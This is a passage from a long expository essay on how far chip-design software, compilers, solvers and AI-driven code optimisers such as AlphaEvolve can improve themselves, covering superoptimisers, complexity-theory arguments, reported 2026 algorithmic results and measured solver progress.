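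Arithmetic causes similar trouble, because computers round their results. In the usual 64-bit format, (10¹⁶ + 1) − 10¹⁶ gives 0, because 10¹⁶ + 1 rounds to 10¹⁶, while (10¹⁶ − 10¹⁶) + 1 gives 1. Vector instructions often add numbers in a different order, so compilers may avoid them unless the programmer accepts slightly different answers. One of the settings in Chen's example allows this. Compilers also miss simpler opportunities. When zeux wrote four short routines that suited vector instructions, Clang 11 didn't use those instructions in any of them.

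The largest gains often come from changing a program's method, and knowing the program's purpose helps with that. If a program sorts a million names and prints only the first, a programmer would replace the sorting with a single pass through the list, while a compiler would normally just make the sorting somewhat faster. An ordinary compiler keeps the programmer's method, though research compilers can find methods with fewer steps for some narrow classes of calculation, and AI systems have begun to rewrite kernels.

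Compilers also have little time to optimize a program. Regehr writes in *Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers* that compilers must not become much slower and should never produce wrong output. Programmers may compile their code dozens of times a day, and few would wait an hour each time for a program that runs 5 percent faster.

### Searching for the best possible code

Superoptimisers search, with no limit on time, for the shortest or fastest sequence of instructions that does a given job, instead of applying rules that people have written. Alexia Massalin described the first one in 1987. It tried every sequence of one instruction, then every sequence of two, and so on, and ran each on a few test inputs to rule out wrong ones. For a function that returns −1, 0 or 1 according to the sign of a number, it found a sequence of four instructions with no jumps. Later superoptimisers use solvers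 to prove that a candidate always gives the same result as the original, much as chip designers compare two circuits.

The search time rises steeply with the length of the sequence. Suppose that a processor has 1,000 possible instructions, counting each choice of registers separately, and that a superoptimiser tests a billion sequences a second. It can test all sequences of three instructions in a second, of four in 17 minutes, of five in 12 days and of six in 32 years. A computer a thousand times faster could search sequences only one instruction longer in the same time. Some newer superoptimisers make random changes to a sequence instead of testing every possibility, as simulated annealing does in chip placement. They can handle longer sequences but cannot guarantee that the result is the best.

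Compiler writers can add what a superoptimiser finds to an ordinary compiler as new rules, which take almost no time to apply. Faster computers can therefore help improve compilers without a person thinking of each rule, so the loop does not have to stop at the fixed point. But each extra instruction makes the search take a thousand times as long, and the rules cover only short stretches of code.

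### The full-employment theorem

No compiler can turn every program into the smallest one that behaves the same way. Some programs run forever without printing anything, and the smallest of these is a single instruction that jumps back to itself. A compiler that always produced the smallest program would have to turn all the others into that instruction. Compiling a program would then show whether it runs forever without printing anything, but Alan Turing's 1936 work implies that no method can determine this for every program.

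It follows that for every optimising compiler, a better one exists, a result computer scientists call the full-employment theorem for compiler writers. Any correct compiler C that always finishes must fail to reduce some program P, which runs forever without output, to a single instruction that loops forever. A new compiler could check whether its input is P, return that instruction if so, and otherwise do whatever C does. It would beat C on P and equal it on every other program.

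The theorem guarantees that an improvement exists, but not that it is useful. Let P be a program that runs C on a copy of P's own source code. If C returns the single instruction, P prints a word and stops. Otherwise P loops forever without printing anything. C cannot return the single instruction, because P would then stop and C would have changed P's behaviour. P therefore loops forever, and C has failed to shorten it to that instruction. A program could use P to build a better compiler, construct a new P for that compiler, and repeat the process without end. Each compiler would be better than the last, with no human help, but only because it could shorten one more program that has no practical use.

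## What complexity theory says about faster algorithms

Computational complexity theory is the mathematical study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. A superoptimiser, for example, needs about a thousand times more computation to handle one more instruction. Some critics of the idea of an intelligence explosion have used the theory to argue that software cannot improve itself for long.

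### The argument from hardness

JoshuaZ, a commenter on the discussion site LessWrong, applied the idea to computer design. Designing a circuit board involves a version of the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest route through a list of places. Managing a computer's memory involves graph colouring, which compilers also use to assign registers. Both problems are NP-hard, so JoshuaZ expected a self-improving machine to struggle with problems that it would need to solve in order to improve. Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

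1. The core problems of chip design and compilation are NP-hard.
2. No algorithm solves every case of an NP-hard problem quickly.
3. A faster computer can therefore handle only slightly larger problems or find only slightly better answers.
4. Each round of improvement therefore adds less than the one before, and self-improvement stalls.

Nobody has proved step 2. It depends on the P versus NP question, which is whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. "Quickly" means in polynomial time, where the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. Most researchers expect the answer to be no.

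Step 3 depends on a simple calculation. Suppose the largest problem a computer can solve overnight has size 100. The table shows the largest problem that faster computers could solve in the same time.

| Steps needed | Largest size now | Computer twice as fast | After ten doublings of speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 100 | 200 | 102,400 |
| n³ | 100 | 125 | 1,007 |
| 2ⁿ | 100 | 101 | 110 |

When the work grows as 2ⁿ, each doubling of speed adds one to the size, however fast the computer already is.

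Ramez Naam, who had used Intel as his example of self-improvement without an explosion, built a similar idea into a model of machine intelligence. Gwern's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* quotes it at length. In the model, a designer of intelligence 1 can build a machine of intelligence 2, and the difficulty grows with the square of the target intelligence, so the first machine takes 4 units of work. That machine works twice as fast as its designer, so it can do 8 units in the same time, which is enough to build a machine of intelligence √8, or about 2.8. The next machines reach about 3.4 and 3.7, and none passes 4.

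This ceiling appears because every designer has the same amount of time and starts from nothing. If each one continues from its predecessor's work instead, intelligence rises without limit but only in a straight line, so it still does not run away. Chip speed rose the same way in the earlier example, where doubling it took four times as much research. The square in Naam's model is also an assumption. Chip layout being NP-hard does not determine how hard it is to design a better computer.

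### Where the argument fails

Step 3 conflicts with the history of chip design. Intel's engineers took about as long to design later chips as earlier ones, even though the later chips were hundreds of times more complex. This would have been impossible if each additional gate had doubled the work.

The step fails because NP-hardness concerns algorithms that find the best answer in every possible case. Another commenter pointed out to JoshuaZ that a designer can exploit regularities in the cases that come up in practice. JoshuaZ later found a technical paper on the average difficulty of such problems, and it seemed to imply that most cases are much easier than the worst. JoshuaZ admitted not following all the details, but conceded that the two points together undermined the original argument.

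The point about regularities is stronger. The best SAT solvers fail on some small random formulas, but circuits are not random. A 64-bit adder repeats nearly the same small circuit 64 times, and a program can use that pattern. Synthesis programs did far worse once Cong and Minkovich had destroyed a circuit's structure. The problem is therefore hard, and design software avoids much of the difficulty by relying on such patterns.

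Engineers can also accept an answer that is slightly worse than the best. For a common form of the travelling salesman problem, two researchers independently found a fast algorithm in 1976 that never gives a route more than 1.5 times as long as the shortest. Nobody improved on this guarantee until 2020, when three researchers lowered it to 1.5 − 1/10³⁶, as Bill Gasarch recounts in *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity. Yet by 2007, according to *Complexity no Bar to AI*, programs had found a route through 1,904,711 places around the world that was within 0.0474 percent of the shortest. They had also exactly solved a case from chip-making, in which a laser had to visit 85,900 points on a chip.

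For some problems, even guaranteeing a nearly optimal answer is NP-hard. JoshuaZ raised this too. Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since proved the unique games conjecture, which implies many such results. One concerns vertex cover, the problem of choosing the fewest points in a network so that every line touches at least one of them. The proof implies that it is NP-hard to guarantee an answer at most 1.99 times the minimum size, or any other fixed multiple below two. But the guarantee has to cover the worst cases, so a program can still do far better on most of the networks it is given.

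Complexity theory also leaves out constant factors, because it describes how fast the work grows, not how long a particular run takes. Moving global placement to a graphics processor made it about 100 times faster without changing how the work grows with the number of gates. Alan Perlis, an early computer scientist, joked that for every polynomial-time algorithm there was an exponential one he would rather run. For example, an algorithm that takes 1.1ⁿ steps is exponential, but it needs fewer than one that takes n⁴ for every input size n from 2 to 227.

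Gwern adds that people often change a problem to make it easier. Chip designers do this routinely. They give most gates the same height so that the gates fit into rows, and they use a clock so that a program can check the timing of each path separately.

Without step 3, step 4 does not follow. Programs that search for the exact best answer still gain very little from faster computers, but most design software does not search for the exact best answer. Even when an algorithm scales well, the self-improvement loop does not necessarily accelerate, because companies have mostly used the extra speed to design larger chips.

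### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A proof that P and NP differ would rule out polynomial-time algorithms for NP-hard problems, but it would leave a wide range of slower running times possible. For example, an algorithm that took 2^√n steps would not be polynomial, yet for n = 10,000 it would need only 2^100 steps, compared with 2^10,000 for an algorithm that took 2^n steps.

In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). It concerns 3-SAT, the form of SAT in which each clause has at most three conditions. Under ETH, there is some constant c greater than zero such that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for the hardest formulas with n variables. Better algorithms could lower the constant in the exponent toward c but never below it. If c were 0.1, a computer twice as fast could handle at most ten more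 variables. ETH was therefore a precise version of step 2, and theorists used it to derive limits for many other problems.

OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explained the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a polynomial factor, the new algorithm takes

2^(C × n × log log n ÷ √(log n))

steps, where C is a constant. As n grows, √(log n) grows faster than log log n, so the exponent becomes a smaller and smaller fraction of n and eventually falls below cn for any c. The algorithm also works for clauses of any fixed length, and it counts a formula's solutions as well as deciding whether there are any.

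A day later Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026). An internal Claude model had found the core of the algorithm on 16 October without human input. Both companies checked their results in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs.

Anthropic's algorithm turns the formula into a network of K nodes in which every pair of nodes shares a string of bits. Each node has a table of numbers that depends on its strings, and the number of solutions is a sum over every way of filling in the strings. Computing the sum directly takes about 2^S steps if there are S bits in all. The algorithm instead adds and subtracts simpler sums, computing each in whatever order takes the fewest steps. It then merges groups of nodes and repeats the process on the smaller network. Each extra level of repetition requires squaring the number of nodes and divides the exponent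 by about √2.

The new algorithm also speeds up some problems in chip design and compilation. For example, a compiler assigning values to three registers could give each value three true-or-false variables, one for each register. It would then add clauses that require every value to have a register and forbid values needed at the same time from sharing one. A function with n values becomes a formula with 3n variables, so the new algorithm applies with little loss.

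Other problems need more variables when translated into a formula. Fortnow notes that the refutation brings nothing new for the travelling salesman problem, because writing that problem as a 3-SAT formula takes too many variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) describes the same obstacle for problems whose solution has to be connected. A natural way to express connectedness is to record, for each of n points, a neighbour that leads towards a common starting point. Specifying one of n points takes about log n bits, so the formula has about n log n variables. The new running time then has an exponent larger than n, which is no improvement on 2ⁿ. Placement has a similar difficulty, since specifying each gate's site takes about log n bits.

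The limits that theorists derived from ETH need surprisingly little change. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) return to an assumption from 1990, the Satisfiability Hypothesis. They prove it equivalent to the statement that no algorithm solves every 3-SAT formula in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps, for any fixed ε above zero. An algorithm with an exponent of n^0.99 would disprove this, but the new algorithms do not get that low. ETH implied that the exponent in the running time for colouring a network with three colours had to grow in proportion to n, while the Satisfiability Hypothesis implies that it has to grow faster than n^0.99, n^0.999 or any other fixed power below 1. Brunner and colleagues give similar replacements for about twenty known limits.

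### Inputs too large to exist

The new exponent shrinks extremely slowly as a fraction of n. If C were 1 and the logarithms were base 2, the exponent would be 0.75n for a formula with 2⁶⁴ (about 18 billion billion) variables and 0.31n for one with 2¹⁰²⁴ variables. Nobody could store the larger formula, because the observable universe contains only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms.

The actual algorithms need even larger inputs to show an advantage. The day after OpenAI's announcement, Szeider used the company's parameters to calculate how large a formula must be before its algorithm stops being an exhaustive search (*OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*). The main version tries every assignment for any formula with fewer than about 2^(10¹⁰) variables. A second version, in an appendix, does so for every formula with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. Szeider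 concludes that the algorithm that refutes ETH is an exhaustive search on any formula that fits into a computer's memory.

*Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (Majdoddin, 2026) estimates how large a formula must be before the new methods are faster than the best older algorithms. For general 3-SAT, Anthropic's original version is faster only above roughly 2^(2.2 trillion) variables, and Majdoddin's improvements lower that threshold to an estimated 2^(8.6 billion). The threshold is much lower for formulas with only as many clauses as variables, but the improved algorithm still needs about 2⁴²⁰ clauses to be faster.

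These numbers result from the way the algorithm repeats itself. Majdoddin calculates that for general 3-SAT, the exponent for each bit in the network has to fall to around a ten-thousandth of its value for exhaustive search. If each level divides the exponent by √2, that takes 27 levels. Each level also squares the number of nodes, so starting with even ten nodes would lead to a number with 134 million digits.

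Computer scientists call a method that is faster only on such enormous inputs a galactic algorithm. Some become practical after further work, so Majdoddin also looked for a limit on improvements, and proved that no algorithm with the same grid-like way of merging nodes can be faster on general 3-SAT below about 2^6,000 variables. This result uses a simplified estimate of the computation required, and it does not cover every design, OpenAI's algorithm among them. Even with improvements that Majdoddin considered justified but had not proved, OpenAI's algorithm would be faster only above about 2^370,000 clauses.

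The SAT solvers that check circuits use a different method, called conflict-driven clause learning, in which each contradiction produces a new clause. They can solve some formulas with millions of variables. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow considered whether any version of the new algorithm could help with practical SAT problems, and predicted that "it will never beat" clause learning. Calculations by Szeider and Majdoddin make this bold forecast reasonable for the methods found so far, which do not improve the circuit checkers in EDA software.

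Other breakthroughs from the same month have a similar gap between theory and use. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Williams, 2026) gave the first substantial improvement in the growth rate for 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. The textbook method takes about n² steps, and the new one takes about n^1.9992. If both had the same constant factor, the new method would save less than 2 percent of the work on a list of a billion numbers, and the list would need 2^1,250 numbers before the work was halved.

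### A ceiling on efficiency

Another commenter in the debate about self-improving software proposed a limit that does not depend on NP-hardness. A program cannot be more than 100 percent efficient at a fixed task, so runaway growth in its efficiency at that task is impossible. If it now takes ten times the smallest possible number of steps, all future improvements together can make it at most ten times faster on the same computer.

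This is correct, but it has been hard to apply because theorists seldom know the smallest possible number of steps. Matrix multiplication became an exception in November 2026. The ordinary method for multiplying two tables with n rows and n columns takes n³ multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two tables with seven multiplications instead of eight. Applying his method repeatedly to the blocks of a larger table reduces the number of multiplications to about n^2.81.

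Later methods had lowered the exponent to 2.376 by 1990, and by August 2026 it stood at 2.371177, according to the list in Computational Complexity. OpenAI reduced it to 2.25, or 9/4, in October and proved in November that no method can do better. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) outlines the proof, which assumes that a faster method exists and uses it to compress certain networks repeatedly until they are smaller than another theorem allows. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2. Gasarch had thought that 2.25 might be the best possible, but he admits in *Reflections on the lower bound on Matrix Mult* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that a proof had never occurred to him.

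The theorem also sets a minimum of n^(9/4) ÷ 2 multiplications or divisions for tables with n rows, not counting additions. For the tables with 4,096 rows in the MIT example, this is about 67 million, compared with 69 billion for the ordinary method. A perfect algorithm could therefore reduce the number of multiplications by a factor of at most 1,024. This limit rises with table size and is eight times higher for tables with 16 times as many rows.

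Nobody knows how to get near that ceiling in practice. For matrices with 4,096 rows, using Strassen's method at every level would cut the multiplications by a factor of five, but it would require many extra additions and a lot of data movement, so programmers mostly use the ordinary method or apply Strassen's for only a few levels. The progress from 1990 to August 2026 would have saved about 4 percent at this size even if the newer methods had no extra overhead, and their overhead is large. Maier concludes that the 9/4 result would not change practical computing, because it describes how the number of operations grows, not how long a program runs.

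The ceiling also applies only while the task stays the same. AI programs often multiply tables of 8-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones because their answers remain good enough and a chip can do many more of the simpler multiplications at once. Similarly, an engineer who wants a faster processor can switch to another design instead of finding the perfect layout for the present one.

### P versus NP is still open

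Fortnow points out that refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) would fall far short of giving a fast algorithm for every problem in NP. Even an algorithm that solved 3-SAT in 2^√n steps would not be polynomial, and the new algorithms are nowhere near that fast. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, December 2026), he wrote that he still believed P and NP to be different and did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime. A reader replied that AI might soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months, which would make such confidence hard to justify. Fortnow's own record supports some caution, since he had admitted a month earlier that in 2022 he failed to imagine AI finding proofs within five years.

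For chip design, whether P equals NP may matter less than which algorithms are usable in practice. Fortnow notes that P could equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use. If they differ, SAT solvers could still work well on the problems people care about. He also asks what a practical algorithm for NP-complete problems would allow, apart from breaking codes, that other methods do not already. Logic synthesis is one candidate, because such an algorithm could find the smallest circuit for a given function even after someone had destroyed its structure.

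## How fast these algorithms have improved in practice

A program that takes exponential time in the worst case can still become thousands of times faster on the problems engineers give it. Researchers have run old programs against new ones to find out how much of that gain comes from better algorithms and how much from faster computers.

### Old solvers on new computers

In *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020) compared SAT solvers from 1996 to 2003 running on a 2019 computer with solvers from 2016 and 2019 running on a 1999 Pentium III. Each solver had 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each of 200 formulas. The researchers also ran every solver on the computer from its own period.

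| Solver | Formulas solved on the 1999 computer | Formulas solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSat (2019) | 77 | 195 |

The new solvers on the old computer solved an average of 94 formulas, and the old solvers on the new computer solved an average of 80. But each group solved 124 formulas, counting every formula that at least one of its solvers solved. Fichte and colleagues concluded that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware, and warned that other formulas might give a different result.

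The table also shows that gains from hardware and algorithms depend on each other. The old solvers solved an average of 53 formulas on the old computer. The new computer alone added 27 and the new solvers alone added 41, but together they added 138, so there is no single correct way to divide the total gain between hardware and algorithms. MapleSat, which won a 2019 competition, was the best of the six solvers on the new computer but the worst of the new solvers on the old one. The researchers had no firm explanation but suspected that its programmers had tuned it closely to modern hardware. Grasp, however, gained almost nothing from 20 years of faster machines.

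Some experts doubt that the algorithms have improved much recently. Two well-known SAT researchers, Karem Sakallah and João Marques-Silva, have argued that the field has had no major performance breakthrough for almost two decades. Biere, Fleury and colleagues (2023), in *The Art of Igniting the SAT Revolution*, answered them by collecting competition winners and other important solvers from 1992 onwards, repairing the code where necessary, and running them all on identical computers. These are some of the results:

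| Solver | Solved, of 300 problems from 2011 | Solved, of 400 problems from 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp (1997) | 35 | 7 |
| Chaff (2001) | 103 | 47 |
| BerkMin (2003) | 125 | 77 |
| SatELite (2005) | 156 | 148 |
| MiniSat (2008) | 193 | 190 |
| Glucose (2012) | 213 | 201 |
| Lingeling (2014) | 203 | 205 |
| MapleCOMSPS (2016) | 217 | 237 |
| Kissat (2021) | 245 | 284 |

The solvers kept improving, but at an uneven pace. When solvers from different years were run on the 2022 problems, the number solved almost doubled from 2003 to 2005, rose by only 15 from 2008 to 2014, and then rose by 32 in two years. The measured improvement also depends on the choice of problems. Kissat solved 15 percent more of the 2011 problems than Glucose did, but 41 percent more of the 2022 problems. Sakallah and Marques-Silva are partly right about the ideas, since all the later solvers still use the clause learning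 of the 1990s. The gains since then have come from many additions to it, such as simplifying the formula before and during the search.

### Integer programming since 2001

Linear programming means choosing numbers that minimise one weighted sum while keeping others within limits. Integer programming also requires some of the numbers to be whole. For example, a routing problem could have one variable for each path a wire might take, equal to 1 if the wire takes that path and 0 if it doesn't. The limits would give every wire exactly one path and cap the number of wires in each channel.

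A solver starts by ignoring the whole-number requirement. This makes the problem much easier, but the answer may send half a wire along each of two paths. The solver then picks a variable with a fractional value, splits the problem into two cases, one with that variable at 0 and one with it at 1, and solves each case in the same way. If even the best fractional answer for a case is worse than a whole-number answer already found, the solver drops the case. Solvers also use cutting planes, which are extra limits that rule out fractional answers without ruling out any whole-number ones.

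Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022), in *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, measured improvements in hardware and algorithms separately. They ran an old program on an 870 MHz Pentium III and on a recent desktop processor, which was about 20 times faster. To measure algorithms, they ran commercial solvers from around 2001 and around 2020 on the recent computer and compared the fastest old solver for each problem with the fastest new one.

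The new solvers were about nine times faster at linear programming, or one doubling every six years, and about 50 times faster at integer programming, or one doubling every three and a half years. Both rates are much faster than the one Proebsting's law gives for compilers, which is one doubling every 18 years. Including faster hardware, integer programming became about 1,000 times faster, so a job that took 15 minutes now takes less than a second.

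The factor of 50 covers only the 105 problems that both generations could solve within a day. Even on the recent computer, the old solvers could not solve 149 of the 240 integer problems in a standard 2017 collection within that time. The new solvers solved these 149 in an average of 104 seconds. More computing time would not have helped the old solvers much, because only 14 problems in the tests took them between two and 24 hours.

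Koch and colleagues show that the same runs on the 2017 collection can give a speed-up anywhere from 37-fold to 8,125-fold, depending on the time limit and the penalty for unfinished problems. Published figures vary even more. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) reports that integer programming solvers doubled in speed every 13 months for 21 years on fixed hardware, a total speed-up of about 700,000-fold. *The Discrete Dantzig Selector* (2015) quotes an estimate of 780,000-fold for 1991 to 2015. But a direct comparison of 1991 and 2007 versions of CPLEX, a leading commercial solver, found an average speed-up of only 68-fold. The old version solved 15 percent of the problems within the time limit and the new one 67 percent, so the time limit probably hid much of the gain.

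Progress has continued since 2020. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) puts the combined speed-up from hardware and algorithms for integer programming since the early 2000s at between a thousand and a million times, and attributes it to decades of small improvements.

### Which algorithms improved and which did not

Solvers could be unusual, since people tend to write about software that has improved a lot. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Katja Grace looked at a wider range of algorithms to learn how quickly an AI made of software might improve. She covered SAT solving, board games, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, optimisation and machine learning, and concluded that algorithms had contributed 50% to 100% as much as hardware.

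Her SAT data show how much the selection of problems can matter. She compared the best times on 189 problems that organisers had used in two consecutive competitions between 2007 and 2011, and found that they fell by an average of 19 percent a year. Times improved by 24 percent a year on problems that had taken over 100 seconds, but by only 9 percent on those that had taken less than one second. Marques-Silva had chosen examples to illustrate fast progress. The time for one of them fell from half an hour in 1994 to a tenth of a second in 1996, while another was still unsolved in 2008.

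Chess programs improved fairly steadily for decades, and hardware accounted for about half the gain. But in the years before Grace's report, nearly all the progress came in a single jump, when a new version of one program came out.

*How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (Sherry and Thompson, 2021) surveys 113 families of algorithms drawn from 57 textbooks, so that its examples were not chosen for their success. Each family consists of the known methods for one problem. A new method counted as an improvement only if its worst-case number of steps grew more slowly with the size of the problem. Just under half of the families had improved little or not at all, while 14 percent had improved by more than 1,000 percent a year on average, typically because a polynomial method replaced an exponential one.

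One of the families finds the run of consecutive numbers with the largest sum in a list. The first method, from 1977, took about n³ steps for a list of n numbers. By 1982 researchers had reduced this to n², then to n log n, and finally to n. There has been no such improvement since, because any method has to read all n numbers. The gain from n³ to n is a factor of a million for a list of a thousand numbers, and a trillion for a list of a million.

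Whether algorithms or hardware improved faster depends on the size of the problem. For problems of size 1,000, algorithms improved faster than hardware in 18 percent of the families, and the typical family improved by 6 percent a year. For problems of size one billion, algorithms did so in 43 percent of the families, and the typical improvement was 28 percent a year. In the 1970s researchers improved 34 percent of the families known at the time, but that share fell in later decades. Sherry and Thompson suggest that some algorithms had reached their theoretical limit and that the easier discoveries had already been made.

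The survey is a poor test of whether chip design software has improved especially fast, as one might expect given that chips have billions of parts. It includes only exact algorithms, which leaves out the heuristics that place and route chips. It also treats a change from one exponential method to another as no improvement, so the whole advance from Grasp to Kissat would count as zero.

### What the gains cost in research

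Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, estimated the returns to research, r, for several kinds of software, using the same growth equation as the model of chips above. For solvers, they measured research effort by the number of people publishing papers about them.

For SAT solvers, their middle estimate is 3.5, meaning that speed doubles three and a half times when cumulative research doubles. The 90 percent range is 1.3 to 6.9. For linear programming, the middle estimate is 1.1 and the range is 0.2 to 3.1. Their simpler calculation, which divides the growth rate of speed by that of research effort, implies that the number of researchers in both fields grew by roughly 7 to 9 percent a year, so the gains came from a growing workforce. Companies have also continued to enter the market. *An overview of mathematical programming solvers* lists new solvers from Cardinal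 Operations, Alibaba, Huawei and Lenovo between 2019 and 2024, some now among the fastest.

These estimates rest on very little data. Each uses a single figure for the average speed of progress over about 20 years. For linear programming, that figure is the ninefold gain Koch and colleagues measured. For SAT solvers, it is a doubling every two years, which Erdil and his coauthors inferred without solver timings. They assumed that hardware doubles every two years and relied on the time-leap experiment's conclusion that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware. That experiment counted solved formulas, which does not translate directly into a speed.

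Much better data exist for Stockfish, a free chess program, with 255 measurements between 2013 and 2024. The measure of effort was the number of tests its developers ran each day to see whether proposed changes made the program stronger. The estimate of r is 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. Dividing the growth rates gives 2.4, almost three times as much, which is a reason to distrust such simple calculations for other software. The estimate of 0.83 could also be wrong if developers ran more tests when they expected progress. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses 1.25 as a typical value for software, with an uncertainty of roughly a factor of ten.

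In the earlier model, growth accelerates only if r multiplied by computing's share of the research effort is greater than 1. Suppose a faster solver helps its developers by speeding up their experiments. With r at 3.5, computing would have to make up more than 29 percent of the research effort for progress to accelerate. At the low end of the range for SAT solvers, the threshold rises to 78 percent. With the middle estimate for linear programming, it is 93 percent, which leaves almost nothing for people to contribute. With the Stockfish estimate of 0.83, progress would slow down even if faster software sped up all of the research, although the data do not rule out a value above 1.

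### Why known improvements reach users late

Ralph Gomory published a method for generating cutting planes in 1958, but commercial solvers made little use of it until the late 1990s. CPLEX's developers then added it, along with other neglected ideas, in a version that was almost ten times faster than the one before, according to *The Mathematics of László Lovász* (2023). The book reproduces a chart that labels the jump "Mining Theoretical Backlog".

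Developers often need a great deal of testing to tell whether an idea works. Listing the same constraints in a different order can change the running time of an integer programming solver, because the solver makes different choices. Suppose that running times vary by 25 percent this way, and that a change makes the program 2 percent faster. A developer would have to run each version more than a thousand times to distinguish the gain from chance. A company that sells design software also has to make sure that the change does not ruin the results for some customer's chip. Koch and colleagues note that new ideas help fewer and fewer problems, so the testing leads to less improvement each time.

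A wrong answer can do far more harm than a slow one, because a company may manufacture a faulty chip if a solver wrongly reports that two circuits are equivalent. SAT competitions therefore disqualify solvers that give wrong answers. A solver that reports that a formula has no solution must also supply a proof, and the problem counts as unsolved if the proof checker runs out of time (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, *The Results of SAT Competition 2025*, 2025). Checking can limit performance. The Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026) entered a version of its parallel solver that checks proofs as it runs, and it did much worse than the institute's winning version, though the two versions also used different solvers inside.

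Adding processors produces answers much sooner but solves only slightly more problems. In the same 2026 competition, the best solver on a single core solved 276 problems with a limit of 5,000 seconds each. The winner on 32 cores solved 300 with a limit of 1,000 seconds, and the winner on 800 cores solved 301 with a limit of 200 seconds. The 800-core machine could use up to 32 times as much processor time per problem as the single core, but it solved only 9 percent more problems.

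Integer programming has a similar difficulty. Extra cores can work on different cases at the same time, but the best new algorithms reduce the number of cases, leaving fewer to share among cores. For some hard problems, most of the running time goes to the first linear program, before there are any cases to share. Of the 13 problems that took the new solvers over half an hour, four ran fastest on a single core. Memory can also limit speed. When Koch and colleagues kept the other cores busy reading and writing memory, one program ran at half its usual speed.

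Graphics processors were of little use to these solvers in 2020, because the tables of numbers in large linear programs are mostly zeros and the standard methods process these tables in an irregular order. *cuPDLP-C* (2023) describes a solver that runs on graphics processors, but its developers had to use a different algorithm. Most interior-point software, one of the two older families of linear programming solvers, still uses a method from around 1990, according to *Optimization in Theory and Practice* (2025).

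As in chip layout, a better component can make the whole tool worse. *Deeply Optimizing the SAT Solver for the IC3 Algorithm* (2025) tested several solvers inside a program that checks whether a circuit can ever reach a forbidden state. The program needs a solver that can answer a series of related questions, and CryptoMiniSat had won a 2020 competition for such solvers. But it typically took almost five times as long as a solver written specially for the program, and it completed 364 checks, while the specialized solver completed 392.

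## AI systems that rewrite chip design software, compilers and kernels

Programmers have improved solvers, compilers and kernels mostly by changing the code, running tests and keeping the changes that helped. Large language models can now propose the changes and a program can test them automatically, so some of this work no longer requires people.

### How AlphaEvolve improves a program

Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve in May 2025. An engineer gives it a working program, marks the parts it may change, and writes an evaluation function that runs any version of the program and returns a score. AlphaEvolve then repeats five steps, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe in *AlphaEvolve*:

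1. It picks one program from a database of earlier versions, along with a few others that may suggest ideas.
2. It puts them into a prompt with their scores and any background the engineer has supplied.
3. A language model replies with edits, each consisting of a piece of existing code and its replacement.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits, runs the new program and scores it. Quick tests come first, so bad versions use little computing time.
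5. Good versions go into the database, where they can become the starting point for later ones.

The 2025 version of AlphaEvolve used two of Google's Gemini models, a fast one to produce many ideas and a more capable one to produce occasional better ones. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) explains that the database of programs balances high scores against variety, so near-copies of one good program do not crowd out the others.

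Superoptimisers that make random changes to a program work similarly, but most of their changes break it. A language model trained on a great deal of code proposes changes that a programmer might try. AlphaEvolve typically needs thousands of proposals, while FunSearch, its predecessor at Google, needed millions. Results were clearly worse when Novikov and colleagues made every proposal start from the original program instead of building on earlier versions. One of AlphaEvolve's best programs, which searches for faster ways to multiply small matrices, took 15 successive changes.

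The method works only where a computer can score the result. It suits kernels and compilers well because a computer can measure their speed by running them.

### Why a 23 percent gain became 1 percent

Gemini's training depends on a matrix multiplication kernel that divides large tables of numbers into blocks. The best block size varies with the shape of the tables and the chip's memory. Engineers had written rules for choosing it, and AlphaEvolve looked for better ones by timing candidates on Google's AI chips, called TPUs. It used half of the table shapes collected from real users, and the researchers kept the other half for a final test. The new rules made the kernel 23 percent faster on average and cut Gemini's total training time by 1 percent.

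Amdahl's law explains the difference. A kernel that runs 1.23 times as fast takes 18.7 percent less time. If that shortens the whole training run by 1 percent, the kernel must have taken up about 5.3 percent of the run, so even an infinitely fast kernel would have shortened training by only about that much.

This gain feeds the next round, because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini. But 1 percent of a three-month training run is about 22 hours. If the next search found improvements in proportion to the computing available, it would find a gain of 1.01 percent instead of 1 percent. Novikov and colleagues call the gains moderate and say each round takes months.

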